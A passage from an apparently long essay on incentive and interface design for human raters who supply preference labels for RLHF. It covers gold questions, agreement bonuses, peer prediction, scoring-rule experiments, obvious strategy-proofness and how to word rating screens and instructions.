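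They conclude from this that gold questions should have clear-cut answers and look like all the other questions. To find candidates, they use an existing reward model to predict the preference on each pair, and keep the pairs where its prediction is furthest from 50 percent. They tested one such model on six preference datasets. On most of them, it agreed with the human label more than 90 percent of the time in the tenth of cases where it was most confident. They suggest that experts could then filter the selected pairs.

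They also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Some gold questions were realistic ones from their method, while others told the rater to pick a particular option. For each type, they compared raters who got every gold question right with those who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining comparisons was larger with the realistic questions. This is good evidence that realistic questions are better at telling careful raters from careless ones, but weaker evidence that they make anyone more careful, because the raters who passed and those who failed were different people.

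Obvious strategy-proofness also needs the clear-cut answers that Liu and colleagues required for statistical reasons. A developer could tell raters that it has answer keys only for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Dana could then be confident that the key matches her view on a clear-cut pair, and she would know that a contested pair has no key, so every answer pays 10 cents. Honesty would be obviously dominant in both cases, unless her tastes are so unusual that the answer she finds clearly better is the one nearly everyone else finds clearly worse.

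Under this promise, once a rater has read enough to see that a pair is contested, she knows that nobody will check it and has no reason to think any harder. The promise makes honesty the obvious choice, but it also encourages carelessness on contested pairs, where human comparisons are most useful.

### Bonuses for agreement

A developer with no key can pay the bonus when a rater agrees with another rater chosen at random. Suppose Dana prefers response A and expects 70 percent of the others to choose B. If she honestly says A, she earns 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.5 cents on average. If she says B, she earns 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 13.5 cents. Her best answer is whichever response she expects most others to choose, as under the example protocol's majority rule, so the scheme is not even strategy-proof.

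When everyone reasons like this, the damage to the data is larger than one would expect from the 2 cents. If 70 percent of raters prefer B and everyone votes honestly, a reward model fitted to their votes scores B 0.85 higher than A. If the other 30 percent vote with the majority instead, the votes are unanimous and no finite gap in scores fits them, so the dataset records a mild preference as a certainty.

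Raters could do even better by not reading the responses. If they all pick the response on the left, each collects 15 cents with no effort. Honest raters whose opinions split 70 to 30 agree with each other 58 percent of the time, so they average 12.9 cents, or 8.9 after the cost of reading. Raters could all come to pick the left response without conspiring, if the habit spread among them.

### Peer prediction for comparisons

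*Peer prediction* payment rules use other raters' answers more cautiously than a plain agreement bonus does. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed such a rule for comparisons, with RLHF among its intended uses. It adds a penalty to the bonus and requires a third response to the same prompt.

Suppose Dana compares the polite email with the curt one. Omar compares a third, formal email with the curt one, and Ruth compares the formal email with the polite one. In each pair, the email just named first is "option 1" and the other is "option 2". Dana gets 5 cents extra if she picks the same option number as Omar, and loses 5 cents if she picks the same number as Ruth. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, who write an answer *s* as 1 or −1, her payment is proportional to

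s(Dana) × s(Omar) − s(Dana) × s(Ruth).

| Omar chooses | Ruth chooses | Dana answers "polite" (honest) | Dana answers "curt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Polite | 15 | 5 |
| Formal | Formal | 10 | 10 |
| Curt | Polite | 10 | 10 |
| Curt | Formal | 5 | 15 |

If Dana finds the polite email better than the curt one, that is some evidence that the polite one is good and the curt one is bad. She should therefore expect Omar to prefer the formal email to the curt one and Ruth to prefer the polite email to the formal one, which is the top row, where an honest report pays the most.

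The argument relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*. If most people prefer X to Y and most prefer Y to Z, then the majority for X over Z must be larger than either of those. The Bradley-Terry formula has this property. Under this assumption, Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning it is each rater's best choice if the others are honest too. They also prove that raters earn no more in any other equilibrium where they all behave alike, though they earn the same in the one where everyone reverses their answers.

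The penalty keeps raters from profiting by always picking the response on the left. If everyone does this, Dana's bonus for matching Omar and her penalty for matching Ruth cancel out, and she gets 10 cents.

Honesty is still far from obviously the best strategy. In the bottom row of the table, honesty earns 5 cents and lying earns 15, so honesty isn't a dominant strategy. To see why she should be honest anyway, Dana has to believe that Omar and Ruth are honest, and then follow an argument about what she can infer about their tastes from her own. That argument can also be false for her. Suppose she likes curt emails and knows that most raters don't. If the others' scores are 2 for the polite email, 1 for the formal one and 0 for the curt one, honestly choosing "curt" earns her 7.7 cents on average, while choosing "polite" earns 12.3. Chen and colleagues avoid this case by treating every answer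 as a noisy reading of qualities that all raters perceive in the same way. That assumption is reasonable for questions about dosage, but not for questions on which the public is divided.

The incentive is also weak. Suppose the three emails have scores of 2, 1 and 0, but nobody knows which email has which score. Dana then earns an average of 10.8 cents for an honest answer, 9.2 for a lie and 10 for clicking without reading. Reading and answering honestly earns her only 0.8 cents more than clicking blindly, but reading takes effort that she values at 4 cents. The bonus and the penalty would each have to be about 25 cents to make up for that effort, and the base pay would also have to rise to 25 cents so that she never owes the developer money.

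A developer would also need extra comparisons, because each pair must have partner pairs that involve the same third response. Chen and colleagues show that this multiplies the number of comparisons by at most six. They checked the rule on existing data about people's tastes in sushi and music, where their assumptions hold only roughly, and found that honest answers still had the advantage. This tested the arithmetic of the payments but not whether people who face such a rule respond to it.

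### Honesty that is dominant on average

Some peer prediction rules guarantee more than a truthful equilibrium. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) calls a rule *dominantly truthful* if honesty maximizes a participant's expected payment whatever the others do, and earns her strictly more in expectation than uninformative answers when she believes the others are honest. The second condition excludes rules that pay her the same amount whatever she answers.

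*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same author, Yuqing Kong, gives a rule with this property. It needs only two raters, who must both answer at least twice as many questions as there are options. For pairwise comparisons, that means at least four questions.

Suppose Dana and Omar answer the same four comparisons, which the developer splits into two halves of two. Each half gets a score:

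- +1 if they agree on both comparisons, choosing option 1 on one and option 2 on the other;
- −1 if they disagree on both, with Dana choosing option 1 on one and option 2 on the other;
- 0 in every other case.

This score is the determinant of a two-by-two table that counts each combination of their answers. The developer multiplies the scores of the two halves and pays Dana a bonus proportional to the product.

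Dana can't raise her expected bonus by lying. Let x be the probability that she says "option 1" when she prefers it, and y the probability that she says "option 1" when she prefers option 2. Her behavior multiplies the expected score of each half by (x − y), so it multiplies the expected bonus by (x − y)². If she is honest, x is 1 and y is 0, so this factor is 1, its largest possible value. If she always chooses option 1, the factor is 0. If she tells the truth when she prefers option 1 and tosses a coin otherwise, it is 0.25. Omar's behavior also multiplies the bonus by a squared factor, which can't be negative, so he can reduce her expected bonus to zero but can't make lying earn her more than honesty.

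This is ordinary strategy-proofness, because it averages over chance, but it isn't obvious strategy-proofness. With a base of 40 cents for the four comparisons and a bonus or penalty of 5 cents, Dana might earn 35 cents by answering honestly and 45 by lying. If she doesn't trust the algebra, she would see nothing on her screen to convince her that multiplying two determinants rewards honesty.

The average scores are also tiny. If one response in each pair is better and both raters recognize it 70 percent of the time, the expected product of the two scores is 0.0064. The stake would have to be $25 for the expected payment for honest rating to cover the 16 cents of effort that four comparisons take. Dana would win or lose $25 in about one batch out of fifteen, and she would win only slightly more often than she lost. Longer batches would make the score less noisy. According to *Limits of Finite-Sample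 Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026), a later family of such rules aims partly at better incentives for effort, which the determinant rule doesn't necessarily optimize.

The guarantee also assumes that the questions are interchangeable before anyone reads them, and that each rater treats them alike. Chen and colleagues designed their own rule because comparisons of overlapping responses violate that condition. A developer might come close to meeting it by drawing each pair from an unrelated prompt and shuffling the order of the responses.

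The guarantees of all these rules concern average pay, so they hold only for raters who care about the average. Zhang (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, points out that this is a strong assumption. If a vendor suspends everyone below a certain score, a small chance of a very low score matters more to a rater than the average does. Zhang proposes a stricter standard: for every possible score, honesty must give at least as high a chance of reaching it as any lie does. No existing peer prediction rule met it without strong assumptions, but Zhang constructs one that does when there are two possible answers.

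This standard is stricter than requiring honesty to pay more on average, but weaker than obvious dominance. The gold question on which Dana was 80 percent sure of the key meets it, because honesty gives her an 80 percent chance of the bonus and lying gives her 20 percent. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore be honest, however they feel about risk. But Dana has to compare probabilities to see this, which she wouldn't need to do if honesty were obviously dominant.

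### Effort and honesty in one model

Most of these rules are designed mainly to elicit honesty, and effort is secondary. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, include both in one model of RLHF, where a rater chooses how much effort to make and how truthfully to report. The model keeps the assumptions about human choices that developers make when they fit reward models.

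Manyika and colleagues ask a payment scheme to have three properties. *Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility* concerns situations such as every rater picking the left-hand response, where nobody gains by reading. *ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility* is a version of the equilibrium condition that Chen and colleagues use, in which honesty is best given what a rater expects of the others. *Effort competitiveness* concerns whether working hard is worthwhile for a rater. Manyika and colleagues propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three.

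Even if they succeed, a scheme with these properties might not be obviously strategy-proof. A Bayes-Nash condition depends on a rater's beliefs about what others will do, and Li's criterion is meant to make such beliefs unnecessary. But the list of properties is closer to a developer's problem than Li's criterion is, because it includes effort, and no payment based on answers can meet Li's criterion for effort.

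### When explaining the incentives backfires

Besides asking which response a rater prefers, a developer could ask how likely an expert is to choose the polite email, then pay the rater according to that estimate and the expert's eventual choice. Economists call a formula for such payments a *scoring rule*. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested one of the most respected, the *binarized scoring rule*, and found that people reported their beliefs less truthfully when they knew how it worked.

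Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, and learned the probability that a random draw had picked the red one. They then had to report that probability. Someone who reported q had a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue. If the true probability is p, the overall chance of winning works out as

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so honesty gives the best chance of winning, whatever a person's attitude to risk. The table shows the percentages when p is 80 percent.

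| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 90 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 80 (honest) | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 70 | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 60 | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Each participant did this for ten rounds, with true probabilities of 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent. They also made two guesses per round after seeing balls drawn from the urn, with similar results. The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report gave them the best chance of the prize. About 60 people took part in each version, and the versions differed only in what else participants learned about the rule.

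| What participants learned | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the truth wasn't 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description in words, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

With full information, most false reports were too close to 50 percent. One participant explained that a report of 50 gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn it was. In another version, people started with no details but saw after each round the chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

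Danz and colleagues tested whether the payments themselves caused the problem by giving 162 other people the same list of winning chances as a plain choice between lotteries, with no mention of reporting a belief. Most didn't choose the option with the best overall chance. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the center.

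A bias like this would matter to a developer because if raters who believe 80 percent report 70, the score gap that a reward model should learn falls from 1.39 to 0.85. In a second experiment, Danz and colleagues asked men and women how they thought they had ranked in a contest they had already finished. Among participants who weren't told the details of the rule, men rated their chance of having come first 15 percentage points higher than women of similar performance did. Among those who were told, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant.

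### Does the experiment count against obvious strategy-proofness?

The binarized scoring rule is not obviously strategy-proof. An honest report of 80 can leave a participant with a 36 percent chance of the prize, while a report of 50 guarantees a 75 percent chance. A participant who compares these chances without considering how likely each urn is will be drawn to the middle, where Danz and colleagues found most of the false reports. On this reading, the experiment supports Li's premise, and the mistake is to disclose a rule under which it is hard to see that honesty is the best strategy.

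The results with the calculator complicate that reading. When the truth wasn't 50 percent, participants who had the calculator to do the weighing still misreported about twice as often as people who knew only that honesty was best. Danz and colleagues estimate that difficulty in combining the chances explains about a quarter of the false reports under full information. Another 38 percent or so would have happened anyway, and the remaining 37 percent come from some other feature of the incentives. Perhaps people liked having a decent chance with either urn, or didn't care about losing one percentage point. Li's theory is about people who can't reason case by case, so it doesn't explain this behavior. An obviously dominant report would still help, because nobody needs to hedge when the worst result of honesty is at least as good as anything a false report could bring.

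The best reports came from people who knew almost nothing about the rule, which is a more awkward finding for the criterion. These people received a plain assurance instead, and only one of the 60 asked for the details. If raters believe such an assurance, a developer may not need a mechanism that raters can check for themselves.

But raters have less reason to believe this assurance than students in a university laboratory. Many contract workers have seen vendors suspend people without explanation. Raters also judge hundreds of pairs and watch their pay, and in the experiment false reports rose after only a few rounds of feedback. The assurance must also be true, so it can't be used with a bonus based on agreement. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about withholding information about the incentive from participants, since people are supposed to respond to an incentive.

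No participant in their experiment faced an obviously strategy-proof rule, so it can't show whether explaining one would improve reports. Such rules exist for eliciting beliefs. Tsakas (2019), in *Obvious belief elicitation*, proved that Edi Karni's mechanism, which uses a rising count, has no obviously dominant strategy, but that a version with a falling count always has one.

Suppose Dana thinks an expert has an 80 percent chance of preferring the polite email. In a falling count, the developer could secretly draw a number between 0 and 100 and count down from 100. If the count reaches the secret number first, Dana gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of a prize. If she stops the count first, she wins the prize if the expert prefers the polite email. At 90, stopping gives her a bet she thinks she has an 80 percent chance of winning. If she instead waits and plans to stop at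 80, she gets either that bet or a ticket at least as good. At 80, she should stop, because waiting longer can only bring her the same bet or a worse ticket. She never has to weigh one possible secret number against another, provided she treats each ticket or bet as a single result. The drawback is that if the count reaches the secret number first, the developer learns only that her belief is below that number.

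Some evidence suggests that such formats help. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared two of Karni's mechanisms in the laboratory. It found that when enough people were naive about the incentives, a clock elicited more accurate beliefs than asking them to state a number.

It may also be better not to use a scoring rule. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compares the binarized rule and another theoretically sound method with simply asking people, without any reward for accuracy. Both methods took participants more time and effort than simply asking, neither clearly improved accuracy, and the binarized rule led to larger errors. This is encouraging about honesty under flat pay, but the participants were reporting beliefs that the experimenters had given them, which takes little work. A rater who has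 to read two long answers has much more to gain by skipping the work.

Danz and colleagues suggest coarser questions with starker rewards, such as asking which event is most likely and paying only for a correct answer. A comparison already has this form. Suppose Dana earns 5 cents extra for correctly predicting which email an expert will prefer. If she is 80 percent confident, an honest answer earns her 14 cents on average and a false one 11. She can't hedge with an answer in between. Misreporting costs her 3 cents out of 14, whereas the student who reported 70 instead of 80 gave up one percentage point out of 84. Honesty still isn't obviously dominant, because Dana may be wrong about the expert, but lying costs her enough to notice.

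## Designing the screen and the instructions

Obviously strategy-proof designs produce fewer correct labels than a majority vote, so a developer should adopt one only if people make fewer mistakes under it in practice. Economists have tested this with auctions, cash prizes and school places, but not with ratings. Their results are also relevant to choices every developer has to make, such as what to show on the rating screen and how to explain the rules in the guidelines.

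### Li's experiment

In 2015, Li tested his theory on 144 Ohio State University students in 36 groups of four. He compared three pairs of games. Both games in a pair should end the same way if everyone plays the dominant strategy, but that strategy is obviously dominant in only one of them.

The first pair was a sealed-bid auction and a rising-price auction for a cash prize worth a different amount to each student. The second pair added an unfamiliar rule that a bidder had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3, which nobody knew in advance, to win. In the third pair, random priority scores set the order in which students received four cash prizes. In one version, they all submitted ranked lists, and a computer went through the lists in priority order. In the other, they took turns picking from the prizes that were left.

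Each group played ten rounds of a game and saw results after every round. The instructions for the two kinds of game were about as long and as easy to read as each other, and gave no advice on how to play. In the table, the price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid honestly.

| Game and measure | Rounds | Honesty not obvious | Honesty obvious |
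|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, average price error | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with the twist, average price error | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes, games with the wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

These errors are large compared with the profit of about $4 that the winner of a standard auction could expect if everyone bid honestly. Over all ten rounds of the prize game, 36 percent of games went wrong when students used lists and 7 percent when they took turns. The most common mistake was swapping the best two prizes.

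Li later had 404 students play the prize game once, for prizes twelve times as large. The outcome was wrong in 40 percent of games with lists and 8 percent of games with turns. Higher stakes did not eliminate the mistakes, even though students who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

The prize game is the closest of the three to rating, because each student in turn picks a prize and gets it, much as a lone rater picks an email and that choice becomes the label. But picking one of the remaining prizes is less work than ranking all four, so obviousness may not explain the whole difference.

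### Watching the price or acting on it

Rising-price and sealed-bid auctions differ in more than obviousness. In a rising-price auction, bidders watch the price climb and see their rivals drop out, while sealed bidders see neither. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features in a 2022 experiment by repeating Li's auctions in Berlin and adding three formats in between.

| Format | When bidders decide | Rising price on screen? | Rivals' exits on screen? | Obviously strategy-proof? |
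|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | In advance | No | No | No |
| Sealed bid with replay | In advance | Yes | No | No |
| Sealed bid with full replay | In advance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live bidding, exits hidden | As the price rises | Yes | No | Yes |
| Live bidding | As the price rises | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the replay formats, bidders submitted a sealed bid and then watched a price rise on the screen. The computer withdrew them from the auction when the price reached their bid. They could not act during the replay, so it did not change their incentives.

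After the first three rounds, the replay alone accounted for about half of the difference in errors between the sealed-bid and live auctions. Letting people bid live, the step that makes honesty obvious, accounted for a statistically insignificant 12 percent. Seeing rivals leave during live bidding accounted for the rest, almost 40 percent. The two economists concluded that people don't look for dominant strategies and have to discover them from feedback.

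Obviousness helped at the start. In the first round of standard auctions, live bidders were off by 6 to 10 euros on average, and the others by 12 to 15. The replay groups caught up about a round later. In auctions with the random markup, which came after ten standard ones, live bidders had no advantage even in the first round.

A benefit that lasts one round could still matter for a rater who judges hundreds of pairs, because raters rarely see what happened to their answers. Without feedback, they may stay about as inexperienced as someone in the first round, so obviousness could matter more for them than it did for the experienced bidders in Berlin. The Berlin experiment left out the prize game, so it doesn't explain why taking turns worked so much better than lists.

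### An obviously strategy-proof rule that did not help

Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tried the idea on a sharing problem in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*. Two students divide 20 units. Each has an ideal amount and loses a point for every unit above or below it. If both ideals are at most 10, or both at least 10, each student should get 10. Otherwise, the student whose ideal is closer to 10 should get their ideal amount, and the other should get the rest. For example, with ideals of 13 and 3, the split is 13 and 7.

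In the simplest version, both students report an ideal at the same time, and honesty is a dominant strategy. In the obviously strategy-proof version, both start at 10 and ask for one unit more, one unit less or no change. If one wants more and the other wants less, the split moves one unit at a time until one of them stops it.

Two further versions gave students more information. In one, the second student saw the first student's report before answering. In the other, both students could change their reports until time ran out, while the screen showed each student the other's current report and what each possible answer would earn. Only the final reports counted, so this was a *non-binding preview*.

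| Version | Students | Games with the intended split | Students who followed the honest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report at once | 52 | 49% | 35% |
| One reports after the other | 38 | 54% | 35% (first), 37% (second) |
| Obviously strategy-proof | 46 | 44% | At most 46% |
| Both report, with a preview | 24 | 74% | 50% |

The obviously strategy-proof version did no better than plain reporting, even though students made the right move 68 percent of the time. One reason is that some splits required up to seven correct moves. If two people each made seven moves and got each one right 90 percent of the time, they would finish only 23 percent of games without a mistake. Students reached the right split 72 percent of the time when it was equal, but only 30 percent of the time when it was unequal.

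With plain reporting, students also often reached the intended split without being honest. When both ideals are below 10, for example, more than half of all possible pairs of reports give that split. Moving step by step removed many of the ways to reach it by luck.

The preview helped because students' early reports predicted their final ones well, so each student could respond to what the other was likely to do. As the other's report changed, each student could also see that the honest answer never needed to change. However, the result comes from only 24 students, and Brown and colleagues ran the obviously strategy-proof sessions in 2021, more than three years after the rest. A new experiment would need to confirm the ranking before anyone relied on it.

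### How far ahead a person has to plan

In chess, an obviously dominant strategy can be hard to find. When White can force a win, the winning plan is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win and no other plan can do better. Yet real players often miss it. Li's definition doesn't require people to predict others' moves case by case, but it assumes that they can plan any number of their own moves.

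*A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) models people with a limited ability to plan ahead. In a *one-step simple* mechanism, people need to plan only their current and next moves. The honest move must then be at least as good as any other, whatever happens later, including their own actions. A *strongly obviously strategy-proof* mechanism requires no planning beyond the current move.

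The earlier procedure, which counts up from 0 to set how apologetic the system's emails should be, is one-step simple. Omar's ideal is 5. When the count is at 1, he can plan to wait now and stop at 2. The result will be 1 or 2, and neither is worse for him than stopping at 1. He can make a new plan of this kind at each number until the count reaches 5. But the procedure isn't strongly obvious. If he waits at 4 and then stops paying attention, the count could run to 10, five steps from his ideal, when he could have stopped it at 4.

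Pycia and Troyan prove that any strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism can take a form in which each person chooses from a menu at most once. If the menu has three or more options, the person gets the one they choose. If it has two, the result may still depend on others, but naming the preferred option is the strongly obvious choice.

The designs that passed the test for a single pair (one rater, the sequential veto and the mixed powers) also meet this stricter standard, because each rater answers at most once. A fixed-fee offer for a batch of comparisons meets it too, at least for the decision to take the work, because a rater only has to accept or refuse.

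The sharing experiment gives this ranking some support. Students chose correctly more often when they could ignore their own future moves than when they had to plan one step ahead. But the version that moved one unit at a time, which is one-step simple, did no better overall. A short planning horizon makes each move easier, but people can still make a mistake somewhere in a long series of moves.

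### Mistakes that may be deliberate

Some apparent mistakes may not be failures of reasoning. In *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) argue that people may pass up a small chance of something good because they would be disappointed if they didn't get it.

Imagine a student in the version of the prize game with lists. If she ranks the prizes honestly, she has a 10 percent chance of getting $15 and otherwise gets $9, for an average of $9.60. If she puts the $9 prize first, she gets it for certain. Under *expectations-based loss aversion*, she also compares whatever she gets with what she might have got. Nine times in ten she gets $9 after a 10 percent hope of $15, which is an average loss of 0.9 × 0.1 × $6 = $0.54. The tenth time she is pleasantly surprised, for an average gain of the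 same size. If losses weigh two and a half times as much as gains, the honest list is worth

9.60 + 0.54 − (2.5 × 0.54) = 8.79.

She therefore prefers the certain $9, even though she understands the rules. When students take turns, she can see whether the $15 prize is still available before choosing, so she has no disappointment to avoid.

Dreyfuss and colleagues reanalyzed existing data from the prize game and found that preferences of this kind fit the data better than preferences without loss aversion. This result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show how many students reasoned this way.

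The two explanations call for different remedies. Explaining the rules more clearly can help a rater who doesn't see why honesty is best, but it won't help one who is avoiding disappointment. Removing the uncertainty, as flat pay does, would help that rater. Disappointment is less of a concern with labels, because a rater who never learns which email won can't be disappointed by the result.

### Telling people to be honest

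A developer might hope to avoid all this by asking for honest answers. The American residency match advises applicants to rank truthfully, and it does so under favorable conditions. Its website also offers tutorials on the algorithm and mentions the Nobel Prize that the research behind it helped to win. Medical schools give further advice, and the decision shapes applicants' careers.

In *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones (2016) surveyed 561 graduating students at 23 medical schools after they had submitted their rankings but before they learned the results. Of these students, 17 percent said they hadn't ranked programs in their true order of preference. Only 5 percent said they had chosen their list strategically, and two people said they had made a mistake. The remaining 11 percent gave other reasons, often to do with a partner, family or location. Rees-Jones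 points out that some of them may have ranked honestly but taken "preferences" to mean only their views of the programs themselves.

Official advice seems to work for most people, but a few still try to outwit the system even though they can't. If rating guidelines don't say whose standard to use, raters may be confused in the same way that the 11 percent may have been about their "preferences".

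Advice from other participants can undo official advice. Rees-Jones cites an experiment by Ding and Schotter in which honesty declined over time when participants could pass advice to those who came after them. Swapping tips might have the same effect among raters. Habits from an earlier system may matter too. Li notes that some applicants in the Israeli match for psychology graduates were clearly not convinced by a lecture demonstrating that honesty was safe. According to *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment*, that match had recently replaced a process that left much room for strategy. A rater who has just left a project that paid for agreement may likewise keep guessing what the majority thinks.

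Passing a quiz on the rules doesn't guarantee honesty either. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), parents and students ranked imaginary schools for money. One version used *deferred acceptance*, the strategy-proof method that the residency match is based on. Across the whole experiment, 88 percent of participants passed the comprehension quizzes, but only 26 percent of parents using deferred acceptance ranked the schools honestly.

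### Descriptions that show why honesty is safe

Another approach is to keep the rule and describe it differently. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) develops *menu descriptions*. A menu description first explains that other people's reports determine a participant's menu, the set of outcomes they could get. It then explains that the participant gets the outcome on the menu that they ranked highest. One sentence is then enough to explain why honesty is best: your report can't change the menu, and an honest report gets you the best outcome on it.

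In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues tested the idea on 287 people at Cornell University and 255 recruited through Prolific. Everyone played ten rounds of the same deferred acceptance game against three computer players, but they learned about the rules in one of five ways. Afterwards they took an 18-question test on whether and why honesty was best.

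| What participants learned | Average test score | Rounds with an honest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the rules | 54% | 48% |
| The full procedure, in the traditional form | 56% | 56% |
| The full procedure, as a menu | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| A short menu description without the procedure | 71% | 59% |

Many people learned the procedure without learning that honesty was safe. Of those taught it in the traditional form, 76 percent solved the final practice problem perfectly at the first attempt. Yet more than half of the same group got all five practical questions wrong, a worse result than they could expect from guessing. One of those questions was whether ranking the best prize second could help.

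Compared with giving participants almost no information, the short menu description raised understanding by 17 percentage points but honest rankings by only 11. Partial understanding seems to have helped little. People who scored below about 75 percent on the test ranked honestly around half the time, while most of those above 80 percent did so in at least eight rounds out of ten. This might partly reflect differences between people, since attentive participants may do well at both. The short description also came with three rounds of practice questions and detailed feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what one sentence on a screen would achieve.

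The method carries over neatly to majority voting, where Omar's answer matters only if Dana and Ruth disagree, though nobody appears to have tried it on raters. A developer could tell him:

> The other two raters' answers determine which emails can still win, and your answer can't change that. If both can still win, the one you choose will win.

Majority voting still fails Li's test, but this description makes it easy to understand how the result depends on the others' answers. Omar still has to trust the developer to count the votes this way.

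*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* suggests adding a stripped-down summary to the full description of a matching mechanism. A rating project could put the full rules in the guidelines and use the three sentences above as the on-screen summary.

### Laying out the screen

The evidence supports some choices about the rating screen more firmly than others, and all of them are extrapolations from other settings.

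A screen should ask for one decision at a time. Some projects ask raters for an overall choice, the strength of their preference and separate marks for accuracy and tone. If a later answer affects how much weight the developer gives an earlier one, the rater has a reason to plan all of them together. It is safer to record the overall choice first and promise that later answers won't change it. But a developer shouldn't split one judgment into many small ones. A rater who moves a slider one notch per screen faces the same long series of moves that the students sharing 20 units couldn't manage.

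The screen should show the consequence of each answer beside its button. For a lone rater, that could be "We will record the polite email as better." In a veto, the text beside one button could be "We will never mark the polite email as better", and the text beside the other could be "Later raters will decide." Writing these lines also helps the designer find flaws in the protocol that better wording can't fix, such as when the only accurate line is "This may or may not affect the label and your pay."

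The wording of the buttons may also matter. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which workers reported whether they were experts or beginners, and beginners could gain by posing as experts. Pairs that included a beginner told the truth more often when workers were asked to state their type explicitly. A button labeled "I think the polite email is better" might discourage some false answers that a button labeled "A" would not. For raters who apply company policy, the label should be "The polite email fits the guidelines better."

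A non-binding preview is a promising option. After the rater picks an email, the screen could show what the developer will record and pay, and let the rater change the answer before submitting it. Brown and colleagues tested a much stronger preview, which showed each student what the other was currently choosing, so their result doesn't show that previewing one's own answer would help. The preview would at least let raters catch wrong clicks.

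Copying the experiment's preview in full would mean showing raters one another's votes, which developers have good reason to avoid. The students knew their own ideals because the experimenters had assigned them, so they could learn nothing about their own preferences from the other student's report. Raters have to read two responses and form an opinion, and someone who has already seen two votes for the polite email may not bother. If raters copy one another, the developer pays for three answers and gets little more information than one would give.

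People also learn from feedback to do whatever the payments reward. In the auctions and the sharing game, honesty was the dominant strategy, so practice and previews tended to lead people toward it. Under a bonus for agreement, a live display of others' votes would show raters which answer to copy. Even feedback about a rater's own pay can do harm when honesty is hard to recognize as the best strategy, as it did in the scoring-rule experiment by Danz and colleagues. A developer should therefore make sure that honesty is clearly the best strategy under the payments before adding any feedback.

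### One instruction, before and after

The following text is invented, but it combines features that many rating projects share.

> Compare the two responses and select the better one. Good responses are helpful, truthful and harmless. Several raters will review each item, and we will combine their answers to improve our models. Please answer honestly. Raters who do not meet our quality standards may lose access to the project.

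A rater could reasonably conclude from this that the safest answer is the one most others will give. The text calls for honesty but doesn't specify whose standard to apply, how the developer combines the answers or what counts as poor quality. The only consequence it mentions is losing the work.

Here is a version for a protocol with one rater per pair and flat pay, in which the developer wants the rater's own opinion:

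> Which email would you rather have the assistant write for this student? We want your own view, even if you think most people would disagree.
>
> - I prefer email A. (We will record A as better.)
> - I prefer email B. (We will record B as better.)
> - I don't want either. (We will discard this pair.)
>
> Nobody else is rating this pair. We will pay you $3 whichever answer you choose, and your choice will not affect the work we offer you later. You can change your answer until you press "Submit".

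The new text states one standard and gives the result of each option. It contains no appeal to honesty, because a rater who cares about the label can see that a false answer would only record the wrong email. It also contains no promise about how the trained system will behave. Ruth, who wants shorter emails everywhere, may still be tempted to choose the curt email, and a bored rater can still click without reading.

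The revised text works only if it is true. If the vendor drops people who often disagree with others, the promise about future work is false, and the developer has to change the vendor's rules before changing the instructions. A developer that mixes in gold questions can't promise that the choice will never affect later work or pay, but it could make the earlier promise to check only pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, and explain what happens to a rater who gets several wrong. For a three-rater majority vote, the developer would replace "Nobody else is rating this pair" with the menu description and would have to remove the notes beside the first two options, because one rater's choice no longer determines the label.

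### What students in auctions cannot show about raters

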